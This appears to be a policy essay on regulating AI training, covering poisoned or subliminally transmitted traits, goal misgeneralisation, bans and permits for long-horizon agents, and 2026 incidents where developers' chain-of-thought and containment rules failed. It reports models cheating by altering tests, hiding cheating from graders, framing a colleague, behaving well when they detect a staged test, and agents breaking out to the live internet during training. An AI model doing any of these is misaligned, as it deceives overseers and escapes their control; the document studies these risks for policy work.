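Cheating can also get into the training data by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) gave models number puzzles that they could either solve or pass by altering the test program. The models learned to cheat from worked examples written by another model, even when only 1% of the examples contained cheating. The habit returned during later reinforcement learning and spread beyond the puzzles. A record of the examples' source would not have revealed the problem, but checking the examples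 could have.

### Harmless-looking data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that one model can pass a trait to another through training examples in a way that checking the examples would miss. They call this subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, ask it to continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and fine-tune a student model on the results. The lists never mention cats, but the student sometimes develops a preference for cats too.

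Subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student models derive from the same original, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites transfer between different models when the teacher's questions cover a broad range of subjects. A trait can pass to the student even when the data is faithfully paraphrased or its meaning contradicts the trait, according to work cited in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). Misalignment can also be transmitted this way.

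Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Others have argued that the effect requires adaptive training algorithms, which adjust the step size for each weight. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) disputes this for cases where researchers implanted the teacher model's trait by changing its internal activity. A training record would show both the use of LoRA and the choice of algorithm, but a regulator could not yet tell which matters.

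Reading the lists would not have revealed that the student would develop a preference for cats. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, conclude that standard audits of the data would miss the signal. The record could still be useful if it included which model generated the data and how that model, the teacher, was related to the student. A regulator could then require tests of the teacher for unwanted traits. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* offers no reassurance here, because it looks for documents about a particular subject, and these data have none.

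### One procedure, several possible models

Even a complete description of a training procedure may not determine how the resulting model behaves. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the developer's tests but behave differently in use. Even a change in the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples, can cause these differences.

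Training a model the same way with a different random seed can change how it behaves. Five of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models became misaligned with at least one of two seeds, but three of those five did so with only one. Golechha and colleagues gave a model the chance to frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, so that the firm would expand its AI trading. A small Olmo 3 model framed the colleague in 65% of trials after training with one seed and in 39% after training with another. A regulator who repeated a developer's training once could easily get a different result from the developer's.

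Results also vary between research groups. Schreiber and Goldstein found no emergent misalignment in GPT-OSS models fine-tuned on insecure code, but Yudelson and Ivanov report that GPT-OSS 120b became misaligned when they repeated the kind of fine-tuning Betley and colleagues used.

Goal misgeneralisation is a related problem. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021, presented in 2022) defines it as a failure in which an agent earns high reward in training and stays competent in a new setting, but appears to pursue a different goal there. The game with a star that is always on the right is an example. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a wide variety of automatically generated game levels, meant to teach skills that carry over to new levels, but the agents still failed in this way after slight changes. Training on more varied levels reduced the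 problem.

Making a model more capable does not necessarily help if it judges its plans by the wrong standard. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that such a model may do worse by its developers' standard if it gets better at predicting what its plans will achieve.

More recently, researchers have looked for training objectives that make the failure less likely. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two objectives. The usual one maximizes the agent's average score over all training levels. The other minimizes the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best score possible on that level.

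Suppose that the star is on the left in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right succeeds on 99.9% of levels, so training on the average score does little to correct it. But its regret on the remaining level is the maximum possible, and training on regret would concentrate on that level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In simple grid worlds, regret-based training methods were more robust, although they did not always find the solution that the proof describes.

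The theory again gave a correct prediction from the objective, but the proof depends on some training levels separating the intended goal from its substitutes. A reader of the plan could notice that the star is always on the right, but nobody can list all such coincidences in a language model's data.

### Forecasts from the data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict unwanted effects before training. They used data that looked harmless but would give a model a preference, such as one for pandas. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found anything suspicious in the data.

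Their own method passes the data through the untrained model and averages the internal activity, *h*. They then ask the model questions such as what its favourite animal is, and replace its activity *a* with *a* + *α* · *h*, where *α* sets the strength of the effect. The answers serve as a forecast of what the model would say after training. For Qwen3-14B, an open model, the share of answers naming the preferred subject was as follows:

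| Subject | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was close for pandas and the UK, but it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and got the direction wrong for New York. Wang and colleagues report the best result from a range of values for *α*, and someone making a real forecast would not know which value was best. Every example in their data carried the preference, and they expect mixed data to be harder.

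Other early attempts to judge training data in advance also use the model's internals. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Hadley and Gultepe found a pattern in the weight changes that the data would cause, and this pattern might help auditors detect some subliminal signals. The most promising methods therefore rely on some of the tools that training rules are supposed to make unnecessary. These methods have a lower standard to meet, though, because a developer can check a forecast by training the model and testing it.

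Instead of relying on a forecast, a regulator could ask for a trial run on a smaller model. This would take little compute and require no interpretability. But Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights, so trials on small models could have missed it every time.

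## Which training methods would be banned, licensed or allowed?

Regulators can make rules for a category of training runs even if they cannot predict what a single run will produce. The strictest proposal would ban one kind of AI agent. Others would require a permit for each large run, cap the computation developers may use, or limit what an agent may do without human approval.

### A ban on long-term planning agents

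*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article co-written by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, proposes banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents (LTPAs). In Cohen's interview with the Center for AI Policy, the host gave the article's definition of an LTPA as an algorithm designed to make plans and to choose between them by how well it expects each to serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Cohen's main example is a reinforcement learning agent with a long horizon.

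If made law, the proposal would ban building such agents above a certain level of capability and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The authors expect these agents to have an incentive to escape human control, and they doubt that testing would reveal it. To learn whether an agent would take an opportunity to escape, examiners would have to give it one, and it might succeed. They could stage a fake opportunity instead, but an agent that recognised it as fake would have good reason to behave well until its release. Cohen warned that researchers could fool agents this way for years, and publish hundreds of papers on the results, without learning how the first agent to recognise the trick would behave.

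This objection applies to testing behaviour, not to inspecting internals. The ban doesn't depend on inspection, because the definition refers to what designers built the system to do, so an official could apply it to a training plan. But inspection could one day make the ban unnecessary. Cohen wants the ban to last until someone can verify that an advanced LTPA would not seize control, and a sufficiently reliable way of reading its internals would meet that condition.

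The prohibition needs a measure of capability that doesn't require a dangerous test. The article proposes calling a system "dangerously capable" if its developers used enough resources that it might have the capabilities in question. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, points out that training compute is the only specific measure of those resources the article suggests. In the interview, Cohen described a fuller procedure in which regulators would list the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimate the compute and the kind of training that could produce them. He called compute a crude measure and didn't commit to a figure.

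Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and production controls to stop developers from building LTPAs unlawfully. Regulators would miss a lot if developers reported only their chips. The coding agent in Zhang and colleagues' study needed only eight GPUs because the researchers started from a model that another developer had already trained. For the reports to be useful, developers would have to state the starting model, what earned a reward, and how long each episode could last.

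So far the ban has influenced voluntary guidance. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) quotes it as a warning to take seriously and advises developers to be very cautious when creating agents.

### Approval for each large run

A permit system would let regulators judge training runs one by one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such a system might develop from existing rules. Companies would first have to notify the government of any planned run above a compute threshold (he uses 10^26 operations). Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, possibly as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to write safety cases.

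The safety case would describe the model's expected capabilities and risks, its security, and the plans for testing it. Independent assessors could review the case. Eventually the regulator might have to approve the training run in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, and would refuse unless it was assured that the risks were low enough. A second approval might follow before release. Companies that refused to take part would lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

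Belfield would prefer to base scrutiny on capabilities, but people often discover these only after training. A compute threshold also limits the burden, since he expects it to affect five to ten companies, each starting a training run above the threshold once or twice a year.

Anyone writing a safety case before training has to predict how the model will behave, and such predictions have been poor. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiment, nobody could have predicted from the plan that DeepSeek-V3.1 would begin to misbehave after step 8 of 40. Belfield's system would handle this problem better than a single decision at the start, because he also expects independent evaluations throughout training. A permit could cover a run up to its first checkpoint and require the model to pass a test before the developer continued.

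The threshold also does not depend on the training method. A run that only trains a model to predict text and a run that rewards an agent for year-long projects would face the same process if they used the same amount of compute. The regulator would learn of the difference only if it required the safety case to describe the rewards and the time horizon. Belfield acknowledges that his scheme would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made it possible to build advanced models without huge data centres.

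### A treaty with a compute cap

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would go further and stop the largest runs worldwide. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which could last for decades. Its limits depend on total training compute:

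| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

The cap is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10^24, both exceed it. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones with that much compute.

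The treaty's most direct rule on training methods applies to the middle tier, where inspectors would check that developers used only methods from an approved list, because a new algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research. The treaty would also restrict research itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations would match one of today's 10^24 runs after a little over four years (3^4.2 is about 100), and an unmonitored developer could then do what the treaty now prohibits.

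A rule based on total compute has to specify whether the compute used to train a starting model counts toward the total for further training. If each GPU performed 10^15 operations per second without a pause, the coding agent's longest run, of 401 GPU-hours, would come to about 1.4 × 10^21 operations and would need no approval. But the starting model has nine billion weights. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model of that size would pass 10^24 operations after about 18.5 trillion tokens.

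Inspectors would enforce the cap by monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist. They also accept that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving governments powers they could abuse, and ending the United States' lead. They think these drawbacks are smaller than the risk from an AI race, and propose reaching the full agreement in stages.

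Softer versions adjust the limit or replace the prohibition. Keep the Future Human, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, would let an agency lower the limit as algorithms improve and raise it if developers could guarantee safety. It would also impose strict liability on whoever trains or runs a highly general, capable and autonomous system, so they would have to pay for any harm even if nobody could prove negligence. The think tank IFP proposes a conditional slowdown, in which regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, set thresholds for them, and give companies incentives to move resources elsewhere once a threshold is passed.

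### Limits on autonomy

Osogami, an IBM researcher, accepts that long-term planning agents could be catastrophic but thinks training compute is the wrong measure of the danger. An agent can get much of its planning ability from computation after training, as it searches through possible actions. It can also store the results of one search to use in the next, or learn continually, so nobody can say where training ends. He would regulate agents by how long they act on their own, whatever method their developers used.

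Before releasing an agent, a developer would file a list of the actions the agent may take, the number it may take in a row before a person must intervene, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The list could not include inherently dangerous actions, such as launching a weapon. The regulator would permit sequences of *T* actions once there was enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions were safe with some margin.

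The reasoning behind the rule works for different measures of distance. Let *g* be an unknown measure of danger, with cases acceptable when *g* ≤ 0. If *g* never rises between two cases by more than the distance between them, then every case within a distance *ε* of one with *g* ≤ −*ε* is also acceptable. With *ε* = 1 and distance measured as the difference in the exponent of training compute, the rule permits 10^25 operations after safe experience with 10^24. With the same *ε* and distance measured as the difference in the number of actions, it permits 1,001 actions after safe experience with 1,000.

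Osogami's approach depends on danger rising gradually, which may not happen with an agent that plans. In the earlier example with invented numbers, tampering benefits the agent only in episodes longer than 60 steps. An agent with 61 steps available would act differently in the first 10 steps from an agent with 60, so it would not simply repeat the safe sequence and add a step. Osogami's rule formally covers this because it requires *all* shorter sequences to be safe, but a developer's records contain only the sequences that its agents happened to choose. He warns that an agent could behave harmlessly until a date after its release. His safety evidence comes from observed behaviour, so it has the same weakness that led Cohen and colleagues to propose a ban.

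Counting actions is also hard. A coding agent can write a program that makes a thousand changes, then run it with one tool call. Osogami says an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each is safe. A strict reading would exclude most agents that can run their own code. For groups of agents, he would count the actions of the whole group, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

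His rule is more flexible than the ban because a regulator could set a generous limit for an agent that drafts documents and a tight one for an agent that controls machinery. But it takes effect at deployment, and agents can do damage before then. The OpenAI model that reached the live internet in September did so during training.

### Methods that would stay legal

Cohen would exempt systems that are essentially pure imitators of people. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) give a mathematical reason in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They consider an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and sometimes asks the person it is copying what to do. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, there is an upper limit on how likely it is with the imitator in charge. So if a human administrator would almost never wipe a company's servers, an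 imitator of that administrator would rarely do it either. The imitator also soon asks for help less often.

The theorem describes an ideal learner, and critics doubt that a real network trained to imitate would contain only an imitator. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer six arguments of this kind. Most involve a part of the network that develops its own aims. In the "deceptive alignment" argument, for example, that part imitates faithfully until it has an opportunity to act on them. Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitation learning is probably safe from existential risk, and a legislature would be relying on that judgement because no examiner could check the network for such a part.

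An RL agent could also be built to be pessimistic. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that considers a set of theories about the world and chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the worst of them. If a bold plan would earn 0.9 under two theories and 0.1 under a third, and a cautious plan would earn 0.5 under all three, the agent picks the cautious plan, even though the bold one has a better average (0.63). A setting controls how many theories the agent considers, and a higher setting makes it more cautious.

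Bengio's alternative is an AI that is highly capable without being an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls it Scientist AI. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses them to answer questions. Both express uncertainty. In outline, the target for an answer is an average over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(answer | question, theory)

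For example, suppose the data make one theory of a disease 70% likely and another 30% likely, and a drug has a 90% chance of working if the first is true and a 10% chance if the second is. The right answer to "Will the drug work?" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. This number does not depend on what anyone does after reading it, so the objective, like that of imitation learning, gives the system no reason to influence the world. Bengio therefore expects the system to lack goals.

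People could still use Scientist AI to pursue goals. Someone could ask it which of ten actions would most increase a firm's profits, carry out the best one and ask again. This loop would choose actions by their effect on a distant goal, even though nobody had trained any part of it to do so. A law that exempted Scientist AI would therefore need a rule for anyone who builds such a loop. The proposal includes a safer combination, in which Scientist AI acts as a guardrail for an agent that someone else has built.

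For decisions about individual people, such as bail or credit, regulators could insist on models that anyone can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this case in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong about it, because an explanation that was always right would make the original model unnecessary. Her remedy is a constraint on training. One method she uses minimises

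error + *λ* · (number of rules)

so that each added rule has to improve accuracy enough to justify itself. On data about criminal defendants, it produced a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences. The list predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

Rudin proposes that no one should deploy an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when a readable one performs as well. A regulator could enforce this today by asking for both models' results on the same cases. The rule works best for data that fits in a table with meaningful columns. It does not help with repairing software or holding a conversation, the uses that worry Cohen and Bengio, because no readable model comes close to matching opaque ones at those tasks.

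In the abstract of his March 2026 talk *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) says that pessimism, imitation and short horizons all seem to unavoidably reduce a system's capability. He concludes that countries will need to coordinate, since whoever adopted the safe methods alone would fall behind. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) suggests that the loss could be large, because it regards agency as a core element of how AI systems can become more intelligent, as well as a distinctive source of risk.

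### Where today's agents fall

When Cohen called chatbots weak reinforcement learners in 2024, he said that the RL algorithms behind them were "just not that good". Their developers also kept them close to imitation. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the usual method, which in outline maximises

reward − *β* · KL(model ‖ base model)

The base model only predicts text. The KL term measures how far the trained model's behaviour departs from the base model's, and *β* sets how heavily training penalises that departure. The closer *β* is to zero, the further training can move the system from imitating text towards maximising reward.

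The paper warns that this restraint can fail. One weakness is that the formula penalises unusual behaviour whether or not it is harmful. If the base model would take an action one time in 1,000, a model that always takes it receives a penalty of ln(1,000), or about 6.9. The penalty is the same if the action is a harmless joke or a theft, and a large enough reward will outweigh it.

Since 2024, developers have applied RL to much longer tasks. Training reinforces the coding agent's first action based on a test result that may come 80 tool calls later. Scher and colleagues see AI systems' growing ability to complete long tasks as a sign that the systems are better at pursuing goals.

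In 2024, an LTPA rule could have exempted most commercial language models as near-imitators. It would now have to deal with one of the industry's main products. The examples below apply the article's definition to several systems:

| System | Does its reward depend on distant results? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Text predictor before any RL | No | Allowed |
| Chatbot rewarded for single answers | No | Probably allowed |
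| Chess program | Yes, on the end of the game | An LTPA, but legal if its capability is below the limit |
| Coding agent with up to 80 tool calls | Yes, on tests at the end | Depends on what "long" means |
| Agent rewarded for a shop's annual profit | Yes, on sales months later | Banned if its capability is above the limit |
| Scientist AI | No | Allowed, unless someone uses it to choose actions |

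The definition gives no number for "long", so a legislature would have to choose one. A simple limit on episode length would be easy to avoid. A developer restricted to 50-step episodes could end each one with a score for how likely a year-long project is to succeed, produced by a predictor trained on how past projects turned out. The agent would still learn to pursue a distant result. Something similar happened in the MONA experiments, where hints about nationality returned once the overseer's approval depended on the model's later decisions.

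The word "designed" would also cause trouble. *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a blog post about the Science article, objects that reinforcement only makes some responses more likely and does not require a system to value reward. Turner makes a similar argument. If this objection is right, a developer could claim that its RL-trained model was never designed to prefer one plan to another, and so was not an LTPA.

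A legislature could avoid that dispute by writing a rule that describes the training instead of the agent's preferences. The rule might cover any model whose reward depends on events more than a stated number of steps or hours after the action, either directly or through a prediction trained on such events. An official could use the code and the reward data to check whether a model is covered.

### The cost of banning harmless agents

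Such a rule would stop many agents that would never have hurt anyone. Cohen accepts that there will "absolutely" be false positives. He is not optimistic about drawing a tight boundary, and says it is too risky to wait until someone can. More research into which agents would take an opportunity to escape could reduce the number of false positives.

Opponents of licensing want developers to be free to experiment, and would regulate how people use AI instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also describe the opposing argument that rules on models put the burden on a few developers and leave everyone else free to use the technology as they like. This argument doesn't fit a ban on long-horizon training well, because users would also lose the agents that do long tasks for them. IFP lists economic growth and new cures among the benefits that slower progress could delay.

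A ban might delay safety research, because some developers hope to have AI systems do much of the work of making more advanced systems safe. The systems doing this work would probably need to plan over long periods. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems of this kind may be unable to solve the problem and may not be safe themselves.

A ban is worthwhile when *p* · *H* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the chance that a system causes a catastrophe, *H* is the harm it would do, and *B* is the benefit people lose by not having it. If *H* is a million times *B*, any chance above one in a million justifies a ban. The ban exists because nobody can safely measure *p*, so the formula mostly shows why people who agree about the facts can still disagree about the ban.

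Scher and colleagues argue from estimates that put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Those estimates cover all future advances in AI, so they can't justify banning a nine-billion-weight model that fixes software merely because its reward arrives after 80 tool calls. The value of *p* for that model is presumably far lower. The case for a ban is much stronger for agents that could plausibly outwit the people supervising them.

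Only the capability limit can then separate the two, and a limit based on compute would do this poorly. If a legislature set it at 10^26 operations, the figure in California's law, the ban would cover every model with long-horizon training that used more compute than that, including many that do routine office work. A higher limit would exempt these models, but if algorithms kept improving, developers might be able to train dangerous models without reaching it.

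Risk also increases by degrees, which favours a graduated rule. A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued that danger rises as training depends more on outcomes, as those outcomes lie further in the future, and as the system interacts more closely with the world. The extreme case would be a system that takes many actions every second and is trained over several years to raise a company's share price. The commenter was replying to the objection, which some people raise, that the difference between RL and Scientist AI disappears in very capable systems.

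A legislature could prohibit training near that extreme, require approval and monitoring for large models trained on tasks lasting days or weeks, and ask only for a report on something like the coding agent. It would have to set the boundaries by judgement and revise them often, but a mistake in the middle tier would delay a developer's product by some months rather than prevent it.

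## What happened when developers set rules for their own training?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic trained models under rules they had written themselves. Some of these rules were as specific as any law a legislature might pass, and both companies reported accidents in which their training did what such a rule forbids. This is the closest thing so far to a trial of training rules, although no law required the companies to comply and they chose what to publish.

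### Hiding the reasoning from the grader

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can reveal cheating that its finished work does not. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that agents' cheating became more complex and harder to detect as the company scaled up RL. The only general remedy was to have people check the agents' behaviour by hand, and they were unlikely to keep up as the agents' work grew more complex. Monitoring the reasoning looked like a promising alternative.

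Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the model has no incentive to keep things out of it. In RL, part of the reward often comes from a grader, a language model that reads a record of the agent's work and scores it. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 for passing its tests, but a grader cuts this to 0 if it detects cheating. The agent cheats in a way that passes the tests and isn't visible in the finished code.

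| What the agent does | Reward if the grader sees the reasoning | Reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 0 | 1 |
| Cheats without writing so | 1 | 1 |
| Works honestly and fails | 0 | 0 |

When the grader sees the agent's reasoning, cheating scores higher if the reasoning doesn't admit it, so training removes the admission and leaves the cheating. If the grader can't see the reasoning, an admission doesn't change the score, and training has no direct effect on whether the agent makes one. The drawback is that the cheating continues until someone reads the reasoning and repairs the tests, but it can at least be discovered.

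The resulting rule is that graders must not see the chain of thought. Coglianese would call this a design rule, the kind he doubts regulators have the capacity to write. But this one fits in a sentence, and whether a developer has complied depends only on what text its training code sends to the grader.

### Accidental breaches

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and used it to scan past training runs. It found that graders had received the chain of thought during part of the RL training of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with outside researchers, who responded in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

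OpenAI looked for damage by comparing graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training, and when OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, it again saw no effect. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put various amounts of training pressure on the reasoning, which did not change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

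Redwood Research mostly agreed that the accident had probably done little harm. Its reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is about things a model rarely writes. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those attempts. That would be about 15 in every million attempts overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). Neither of OpenAI's measurements would detect so small an effect, yet the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%. OpenAI staff considered the scenario unlikely but said they could not share why.

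A tiny share of a frontier training run can still be a lot of training. The reviewer guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict on 1% of the affected 1.5%, the reasoning would have influenced the reward on 1.5 billion tokens of training. That may be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly RL makes a model's reasoning misleading. OpenAI treats the true figure as a trade secret.

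Even in the bad scenario, the reviewer expected the model's reasoning to still usually reveal an attempt to do damage. But developers would lose earlier evidence that the model had dangerous goals. Later models trained partly on its outputs might also inherit the problem.

Anthropic had already reported larger breaches. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward function in around 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. An earlier, separate error had affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Training also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, but apparently because Anthropic had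 not decided whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research suspects that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours, and that setting up a process to catch faulty tasks in advance should have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood Research does not take the lapse as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in its argument that the models were safe.

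One suggested check is to read 100 random examples of what the grader received. If 8% are faulty, the chance of missing them all is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. At OpenAI's rate of 1.5%, the chance is 22%, and an inspector would need to read 199 examples to bring it below 5%. At 0.01%, an inspector who read 100 examples would almost certainly miss the fault, and would need to read about 30,000 to get below the same 5%. For faults that rare, a program can change only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and check whether the reward changes.

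These checks have a large advantage over inspecting a network's internals because they need no theory of what the network is doing. They do need access to the developer's records. In the same post about Anthropic's errors, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this problem in its own training. Despite its good contacts at OpenAI, Redwood could not have known what the scan would later find.

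Perfect compliance would not guarantee readable reasoning either. Training on a model's final answers can change how it reasons, because habits learned in the answers can spread to the reasoning. A model can also learn from an earlier model whose reasoning was already misleading. Redwood Research thinks these effects could easily matter more than OpenAI's accident, and warns activists and AI companies against focusing too much on this one rule. A regulator could add a performance rule by setting a minimum monitorability score. OpenAI already measures monitorability during training, but that score would have missed the rare omissions that worried the reviewer.

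### Pausing training

Other rules determine whether a training run may go ahead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

This rule became relevant in the summer of 2026. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at this level can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model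 citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI acted before it knew that Astra had crossed the threshold. It confirmed the crossing only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. A rule that applies whenever a developer cannot rule out a danger avoids one of the main difficulties with inspecting internals, because the regulator doesn't have to prove that the danger exists. The developer has to produce the evidence, and must hold off training until it does.

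The pauses soon extended beyond Astra's security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in RL training of its latest models intended for deployment. The company was also holding back its largest planned RL run while it used smaller-scale training to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. Many Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure systems, and safety research had priority. OpenAI said the cost and delay to its research were great. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments in 2026.

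A pause is easy to define, but OpenAI was vague about what would end this one. It wanted "more evidence of alignment" before the largest run but did not say how much or what kind. If the small trials use smaller models, they could also miss problems that appear reliably only in large ones, like those in Schreiber and Goldstein's study.

### A safety case that failed

By September, OpenAI was using safety cases to assess whether a training run could safely continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments about whether a system is safe to deploy, which is a later stage.

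One of these arguments failed on 20 September. An agent training on a search task was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web, but it reached the live internet and questioned a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model would be unable to reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but monitoring did raise an alert within 15 minutes.

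NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts the incident on 2 September, but OpenAI's own report gives the 20th.

OpenAI expected the run to halt automatically when the problem was detected, but it didn't, and staff were then unsure whether they should halt it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert or pausing the activity applied here, staff missed it by about two hours.

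OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". An official who checked only the reward would have found nothing wrong with this run. A model can still do what the reward penalises many times before it learns not to, and until then safety depends on containment and monitoring. A rule about rewards would therefore also need rules about where training takes place.

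On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposed requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee and developers cannot yet argue for safety as rigorously as the aviation and nuclear industries do.

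The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what such a document would cover. Developers would use AI agents and human reviewers to clean their training data. They would tune graders to penalise cheating, without showing them the model's reasoning. They would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which training must stop. Partly trained versions of the model would be used to attack its containment, and transcripts would be stored where nobody could alter them later. Monitoring would page a member of staff and pause the run automatically, which had failed to happen eight days earlier. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a model's internal use and public release would need separate arguments.

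Most of this is management-based regulation in Coglianese's sense. The written argument helped after the September failure because OpenAI had stated its assumptions in advance and could identify which one was wrong and which controls to repair. But writing down the false assumption did not stop OpenAI from approving the run, so the document's value depended on the testing behind it.

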